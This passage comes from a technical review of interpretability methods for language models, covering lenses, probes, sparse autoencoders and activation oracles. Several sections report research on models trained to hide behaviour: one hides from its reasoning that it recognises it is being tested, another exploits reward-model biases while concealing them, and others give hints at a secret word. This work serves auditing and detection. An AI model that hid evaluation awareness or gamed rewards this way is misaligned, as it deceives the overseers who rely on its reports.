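The first experiment prompted the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and name it. The researchers computed each concept vector by recording the model's state after a prompt like "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept vector, so they rescaled all the changes to the same size. A second experiment used 90 two-step questions. Each vector was the average state over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways, minus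 the average over all intermediates. Its J-space component accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

| Direction of the swap | Naming an item: target among top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space weights held fixed | 0% | 6% |

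The first experiment partly confirms what the method assumes, because lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model output a word. The second experiment is more informative because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. A small part of the vector produced most of the effect in that experiment, but the rest still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

In the last row, the researchers held the relevant J-space weights at their values from the unmodified run. They took the drop from 28 to 6 per cent to mean that the remainder works by making later layers write the concept back into the J-space. This is plausible, but holding the weights fixed also keeps the original concept active at every layer, which would work against the swap even if the remainder had a separate route to the answer.

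Some tasks don't depend on the J-space, even when the relevant concept is visible there. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, then swapped the concept of that language for another in the J-space at the question's tokens. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and it gave "Bonjour" for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

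Across eight passages, the swap changed the reports and inferences on essentially every trial but had little effect on continuation and detection. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so one couldn't predict from its presence there whether the model would use it. The swap didn't change the passage itself, so the model could presumably use the Spanish words directly when continuing it.

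Information can also guide the output without appearing in the lens. When a model continues text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the number of characters to break each line in the right place. In 11 such passages, numbers were essentially absent from the lens while the model wrote the continuation, but they appeared when it was asked how long a line was. In one example, swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65", but the same swap didn't move the line break during continuation. Not finding a piece of information in the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

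### How well the results hold elsewhere

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted a Jacobian lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four positions because the state vectors there have unusually large norms. A sample of this size seems to be enough, since a lens fitted on ten prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Sonnet 4.5.

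Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results are mixed. Reading and changing the intermediate concept both worked in tests with multilingual prompts and typing errors. Swaps in the naming task had a weak positive effect. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes in the experiment or a less capable model.

The result for two-step questions, the most important case, differed from Anthropic's. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. If so, the model could answer a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne without two-step reasoning, by working out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel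 and adding them. Anthropic's comparison of depths is evidence against this explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but the explanation remains open for Qwen.

An attempt on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million) went worse. On 60 new prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the fitted lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The small model's lens was first fitted on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the token's typical rank under this lens in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens still ranked it higher at every layer. The improvement suggests that extreme values at early tokens were distorting the average.

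This failure is partly unsurprising, since the Jacobian lens also predicts the next token poorly in Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after that, where averaging over later positions should have helped. The attempt didn't include a search for unspoken intermediates, and models this small may have few of them. Still, the lens's advantage can't be assumed for every model.

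Another test is whether the lens can detect a particular unspoken thought on a particular prompt. This is hard to score, because researchers rarely know what a model has silently recognised. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created labels by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its final answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol matched the model's view of the prompt reasonably well, appearing in less than 1 per cent of answers when the researchers stated in the system prompt that the model wasn't being evaluated.

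The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states at earlier positions. They scored each state by the probability that the Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation. Some versions of the score subtracted the probability of words about deployment or of unrelated control words. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

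The best of 22 such scores, read just before the model began its reasoning, reached a median AUC of 0.717 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.661 for the best linear probe. Another score, labeled "Anthropic", reached only 0.531. The 0.717 is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of many scores on the same data. On one of the four benchmarks, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol almost perfectly. On another, Triggers, the best score was near chance at 0.516.

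These numbers make the lens a poor detector for this purpose, but they don't contradict the swap experiments. A model trained intensively to emit a symbol may do so by habit, and Gurnee and colleagues report that habitual processing can bypass the J-space. A detector that misses practised behaviour would still be a problem for monitoring. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, less so for confirming them.

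### Do models think in English?

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues decoded English words from the middle layers of a model processing text in other languages. Many readers took this to mean that such models think in English. Gurnee and colleagues add a causal test. They asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer 大. When they swapped the lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

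But the words a lens shows depend on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. One prompt asked in Chinese for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

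In a control on a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the researchers refitted each lens on different texts in the same language. The first three rows show how often two lenses gave different top tokens.

| Comparison on Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese lenses disagree | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two English lenses disagree | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
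| Two Chinese lenses disagree | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| English and Chinese lenses share a dominant feature | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |

On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer, which is more than sampling noise can explain. English and German lenses often disagreed too, even though the languages share an alphabet and the researchers had left out words that look alike in both. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens showed mostly Latin script across the layers and the Chinese lens showed mostly Chinese. A researcher with only one of these lenses could have concluded that the model was computing in English or in Chinese, depending on the lens. Using 300 texts per lens made this split less common, but the lenses' top tokens still differed about as often.

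Gurnee and colleagues had also varied the text used to build their lens and found no meaningful improvement. That doesn't conflict with He and colleagues' finding, because a lens can recover the right concept equally well even when the word it outputs is in another language.

The last row of the table comes from Sparse Readout Prism, the method after which He and colleagues named their paper. It looks beneath the tokens for what they have in common. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, on the rows of the unembedding:

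u(token) ≈ average row + sum of (weight × feature)

A token's score then splits into one contribution per feature, plus an error. For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" above "insect" by 20.37 in Qwen3.5-2B. The features contributed 20.43 and the error −0.06, with the largest contributions coming from features related to software defects. The reconstruction is usually less exact. Across six models, it had the right sign and was within half of the true value for 72 to 81 per cent of logit differences.

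The dictionary comes from the unembedding alone and doesn't depend on the text used to fit a lens, so He and colleagues could use it to compare lenses feature by feature. "London" and 伦敦 had the same dominant feature. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token, the dominant feature was the same in 44 per cent of cases on Qwen and about 60 per cent on Ministral. The full patterns of contributions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 across the two languages, compared with less than 0.10 for unrelated concepts and 0.98 to 0.99 for Ministral lenses refitted in the same language. Much of the concept therefore stays the same when the lens changes, though the match is far from complete.

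This weakens the case that models think in English, including the causal evidence. If the lens vectors for "big" and 大 share a large component, swapping the vectors for English words also changes the shared part, so the Chinese answer will change whether or not the middle layers use anything specifically English. Testing whether they do would require changing only what distinguishes "big" from 大, while preserving their shared meaning.

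Wendler and colleagues' result came from the plain logit lens, which, unlike a Jacobian lens, isn't fitted to text. It still depends on the unembedding, which may favour English. Nanda suggests that English tokens might have longer unembedding rows, which would make their scores vary more and so rank at the top more often. He still thinks English is probably the default in the models Anthropic tested, and expects Chinese models to use a mixture. The evidence supports a representation largely shared across languages, but doesn't settle whether it is closer to English than to other languages.

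### Concepts without a token

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can represent a concept with a single vector only if the tokenizer has a token for it. The concept of a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's instructions) shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to combine them. Many tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so there is no vector for twenty-two. This may be one reason why swaps of number words worked so poorly, though Gurnee and colleagues say the model might instead handle small numbers outside the J-space.

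The vocabulary can also reveal concepts that an English tokenizer would hide. Qwen's has tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 (roughly "what meaning"). Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed this token and three similar ones after lines whose genre was unclear, such as "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break. Words like "song" and "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When they subtracted these tokens' vectors, the model was less likely to recognise puns or continue a rhyme. For example, after "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs and missed the joke.

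They call the finding preliminary. It rests on two hand-picked prompts for each type of task, and removing the vectors' entire contribution had little effect, unlike subtracting more than was there. If the phrases do mark an attempt to resolve an ambiguity, a model with an English vocabulary might make the same attempt without any single token that shows it.

Combining several tokens is one way around the limit. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) averaged the lens vectors of words that express uncertainty and subtracted the average for words that express certainty. They did this for four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence. Pushing states along the resulting directions made models hesitate even on simple questions. They also used the directions to predict which answers would be wrong, and these predictions outperformed established methods on three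 reasoning models without labelled answers. Their final score multiplies the lens-based measure by the average entropy of the model's predictions, so its success can't be credited to the lens alone.

Longer lists of words still wouldn't show how the concepts are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could reflect the thought that spiders have eight legs or a count of eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats a state as an unordered collection of concepts, and that the model may organise them in ways a list can't show.

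## Does decodable information take part in the computation?

A lens shows only what tokens can express. To look for other properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a request is harmful, researchers train a probe. They collect hidden states from one layer, label each with the property, and fit a small classifier to predict the label. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

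where w is a learned direction, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the language model stays frozen. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on states it wasn't trained on.

High accuracy shows that a function of this kind can predict the label from the state on data like the test data, but not that the model has computed the property. For example, a probe trained to name a country's capital from the state at the country's name, such as "France", would succeed even on the embedding, before any layer has run, because it can memorise which capital goes with which country. Testing it on new prompts about the same countries wouldn't reveal the memorisation.

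### How much does the probe learn by itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe memorises. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the states of ELMo, an early language model built on a recurrent network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same at every occurrence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The proposed measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

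| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest does nearly as well on random ones. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read there.

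Later work found problems with this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tags never depend on context, while real tags do, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, though the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, so memorising adds to the total.

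A control task is most useful when it preserves the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.28 on Llama and 0.26 on Qwen.

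### Removing a property

A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the state and checking whether the model gets worse at its usual task. To remove one direction, subtract the state's component along it:

new h = h − (w · h / w · w) w

Removing one probe's direction may not be enough to test whether a model uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose a model stores the part of speech twice, so that the state is (1, 1) for nouns and (−1, −1) for verbs, and later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe with w = (0, 1) is always right. Removing its direction leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the model's output doesn't change. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the part of speech, when it uses the first copy. Elazar and colleagues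 therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label.

They applied this to BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also restored the property as explicit labels and retrained the output to use them, which should repair the damage if only that property was lost. The table shows results for the last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal.

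| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

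Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well in BERT's last layer, but removing this information there did not reduce accuracy. This only means that BERT no longer needs the information at that layer. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word BERT had to predict and removed phrase boundaries from middle layers, accuracy fell.

The large drops in the table are less convincing than they look. BERT's states have 768 numbers, so removing up to 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property.

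They then tried mean projection, which removes the directions between the average states of the classes. In the noun example this direction is (1, 1), so one step clears both copies. For grammatical relations, mean projection removed only 41 directions and reduced accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent, while removing 41 random directions barely changed it. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, reduced accuracy to 86.8 per cent. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of the 87 in the original experiment.

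### Unused information and hidden causes

A model can contain decodable information that it doesn't use, and it can use information that isn't decodable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each; this one reads its answer from an extra vector called the CLS token. Huang and Chang ran the model on an image of a square and a rectangle and on the same image without the rectangle, then copied hidden states from one run into the other.

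The square appears in both images, so patching its state should change nothing if that state describes only the square. But patching it in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2, even though linear probes recovered the count poorly from object patches there. In the last layers, probes on object patches were over 90 per cent accurate, but patching those states had no effect. For the CLS token, probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

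Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention still reads from the object patches in the middle layers but not in the final ones. The middle layers may also lack a precise count, as the probe results indicated. Patching the rectangle's state from an image with three objects into one with a single object raised the answer to 2, but never to 3.

The specific layers will differ in language models, but attention plays the same role. After the last attention block, no information moves between positions, so the state at "France" can no longer affect the prediction at "is", however easily a probe reads "Paris" from it. Information in the final layer can also go unused because the unembedding reads it differently from the probe. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), probes on final-layer states recovered the correct answer on 73.9 per cent of the trials where the model had answered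 wrongly, compared with about 2 per cent by chance.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the nesting depth, but removing the depth direction didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. However, interventions on the queries and keys showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes, even though removing them had little effect.

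Larger models show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded a concept's category from all four models it tested. In Qwen3 14B, though, changing the decoded directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. To find others, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which He and colleagues used on the unembedding, on unlabelled hidden states. The autoencoder first computes how active each feature is, then rebuilds the state from the active ones:

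z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ · (sum of z)

averaged over many states. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to use few features at a time. The columns usually have length 1, since the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by making z small and the columns long. Some newer versions, such as TopK, have no penalty and simply keep the k most active features.

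A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model uses the learned features. In the earlier triangle example, A and B together give the state (1/2, √3/2). A dictionary containing A, B and C can write this as A + B, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing at that state would reconstruct it equally well with a penalty of only λ. If A and B often occur together, training favours the merged feature, even if the model treats them separately. The penalty also causes some reconstruction error. When A alone is active at strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, slightly below the true strength.

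Researchers usually get a feature's label from another language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short description. Another instance used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature, and they scored the label by the accuracy of these predictions. Such a label is based on where a feature is active, not on what the model does with it.

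Labels can also be wrong about where a feature is active. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989.

### Are these the model's own features?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the right features by building artificial states, each with 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. They found the common features and missed most of the rare ones.

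The part of a state that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can contain useful information too. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, and found that probes trained on reconstructions did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original states.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may replace a feature for cities with separate features for European and Asian cities. Researchers call this feature splitting. The training loss does not measure which version is closer to the model's own concepts.

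Even with the size fixed, the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting point (the seed). In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. A typical run's features reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average, but some reappeared in almost none.

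Removing the unstable features hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the space in each run, so the runs seem to have produced different axes for that region.

Even an untrained network can yield features that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders' label scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for trained models. Features may therefore be interpretable partly because of patterns in the text, which a random network preserves to some extent.

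Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder. When they kept each feature's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above, labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and editing facts through the features worked about as well as usual. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves considerable room to learn. When the random directions were fixed, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so learning the directions helps with editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

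### Comparisons with simple probes

If sparse autoencoders find a model's real concepts, a probe built on a few of their features might need less data or generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on validation data, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus probes on autoencoder features. With plentiful data, a feature probe scored best on 14 datasets, and including feature probes slightly lowered average test performance. Feature probes didn't help with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either, and they often generalised worse to altered prompts. For example, a feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on their French translations.

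Much of one apparent advantage of autoencoder features came from a weak baseline. When probes read only the last token, those using autoencoder features beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Letting them combine features from the whole prompt raised this to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that positive and negative results from different groups need not conflict, because their features, classifiers and baselines differ.

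Smith and colleagues found that linear probes on the full state detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Probes on about 20 sparse autoencoder features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of this gap, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

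Interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that even a perfect decomposition might not improve such classifiers. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, and they may not. Smith and colleagues accept that "harmful intent" may not be a basic concept in the model, but still see the gap as evidence against the practical usefulness of sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using artificial data with known features. Probes trained to detect those features reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. However, only the probes were trained on the true labels.

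Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues used them to find formatting differences that would have let probes classify examples without detecting the intended concept. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature active on punctuation to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But an ordinary probe led them to the same flaw, so autoencoders need to be compared with simple methods for discovery too. Marks thinks autoencoders could also be used to remove an unwanted concept from a classifier when no labelled data isolates that concept.

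### What counts as evidence of use?

The most informative intervention replaces a decoded value with a different one and predicts how the output should change. If w is the decoded direction and h′ a state from another prompt, the exchange is

new h = h + ((w · h′ − w · h) / w · w) w

For example, a direction might separate France from Italy. If the model uses that direction to name a country's capital, setting the state's value along it at "France" to the value for Italy should change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the direction could make the answer wrong for many reasons, but few of them would make it "Rome". The swaps with the Jacobian lens relied on the same reasoning.

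*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested whether a language model uses the information that probes can read from it, using sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. A good predictor tracks how probable each hidden state is. Probes could read these probabilities from the language model, and patching in different probabilities changed its output accordingly. Probes could also read simple statistics about which symbol tends to follow which, but the model seemed not to use these when good prediction required a longer context.

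An effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction has the role its label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a direction that marked repeated names in a small model, at a stage of training when the model chose between names less accurately than chance. If this direction caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. A direction may also represent something that only correlates with the labeled property, and changing that direction alone may create a state that the model never produces by itself. The same problems affect methods that learn which subspace to exchange.

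If an exchange has no effect, the model may still use the property through another copy, or later layers may rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. An exchange that has an effect shows that later computation depends on the direction, but it doesn't show which blocks read the direction or what they compute from it.

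## Can a hidden state be described in sentences?

A lens that shows "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are related, but a sentence could. Several methods therefore use one language model, called the verbaliser, to describe the hidden states of the model under study, called the target. The two often start as copies of the same network.

### Inserting a state into another prompt

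*Patchscopes* (2024) presented a general method that needs no training. A researcher runs the target model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at one position. The researcher then runs a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me about x", replaces the state at "x" with the saved one, and lets the model continue the text. If the saved state encodes Paris, the continuation may describe Paris.

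The researcher chooses a prompt, a position, a model and a layer for each of the two runs. The logit lens is the special case in which the saved state goes directly into the last layer of the same model. If the runs use different models, a trained map has to translate between their states.

Having so many options can make the method look better than it is. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, in which the researcher inserts the state into each layer of the verbaliser in turn and counts a question as answered correctly if any of the outputs contains the right answer. A 32-layer verbaliser therefore gets 32 attempts at each question.

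### Training a model to answer questions about states

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the target's states. For example, when the target has instructions to talk like a pirate, the verbaliser receives a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" along with the target's states from the conversation, and learns to give the answer that follows from the instructions.

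Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of more varied kinds. They added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the states. To insert a state v, they add it to the oracle's own state h at a placeholder token:

new h = h + |h| · v / |v|

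The rescaling gives the inserted vector the same length as the one it joins.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. This is good evidence that the oracle gets information from the states, because the word wasn't in the prompts and the oracle couldn't have learned it in training, which used only states from the original model.

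Oracles also fail at tasks that look easier. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post from March 2026, an oracle that read the states just before an answer predicted whether the model would choose A or B barely better than chance (AUC 0.55). It also invented answers to arithmetic problems.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced some of the poor results to a bias towards answering "No". On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits gave an AUC of 0.83. Their improved oracles still hallucinate often, though sampling several answers helps. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Keeping only the items on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised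 accuracy to 94.3 per cent, but left only 19.4 per cent of the items. This filter can't remove errors that the oracle makes consistently.

### Scoring a description by reconstruction

Question-answering needs training examples with known answers, and nobody has a full list of what a state encodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need such a list. It scores a description by whether a second model can rebuild the state from it.

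A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both initialised from the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the rescaled hidden state replaces one token's embedding, and generates a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor predicts the original state from this text alone. It keeps the target's layers up to the one the state came from, and applies a learned linear map with an offset to its own state at the last token.

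An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never encountered a state from the middle of the network as a token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model would probably be using to predict the next token. They trained both parts on pairs of states and summaries. Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps, given here as in the version for open models:

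1. Collect states h from ordinary text and scale each to length 1.
2. Have the verbaliser sample several descriptions z of each state.
3. Have the reconstructor predict a state ĥ from each description, and give the description the reward r = −|h − ĥ|².
4. Update the verbaliser to make descriptions with above-average rewards more likely, and update the reconstructor to reduce its error.

If ĥ also has length 1, the reward equals 2 · cos(h, ĥ) − 2. Two descriptions that lead to cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 receive rewards of −0.2 and −0.6, so training favours the first. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its sampling of discrete words. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

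The NLAs typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the states after the first stage of training, and 60 to 80 per cent after reinforcement learning. Their descriptions also became more informative in five tests with known answers, on three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as on classification questions, where accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The paper notes that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that anyone needs the states to answer them.

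The auditing benchmark is closer to practical use. It tested AI agents on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score answers during training. The training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of these biases. An agent had to work out why the model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

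The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictitious study, and its descriptions could have come from this knowledge instead of the states. But NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases without mentioning reward models, which suggests that the states mattered too. An auditor can use information from either source, but someone who wants to know what a particular state encodes needs information that comes from the state itself.

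### Why good reconstructions can contain false details

NLA descriptions often contain plainly wrong details. One passage introduced a musician by his stage name and gave his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving a person's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then "Tracy Ellzell".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers recommend reading for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods.

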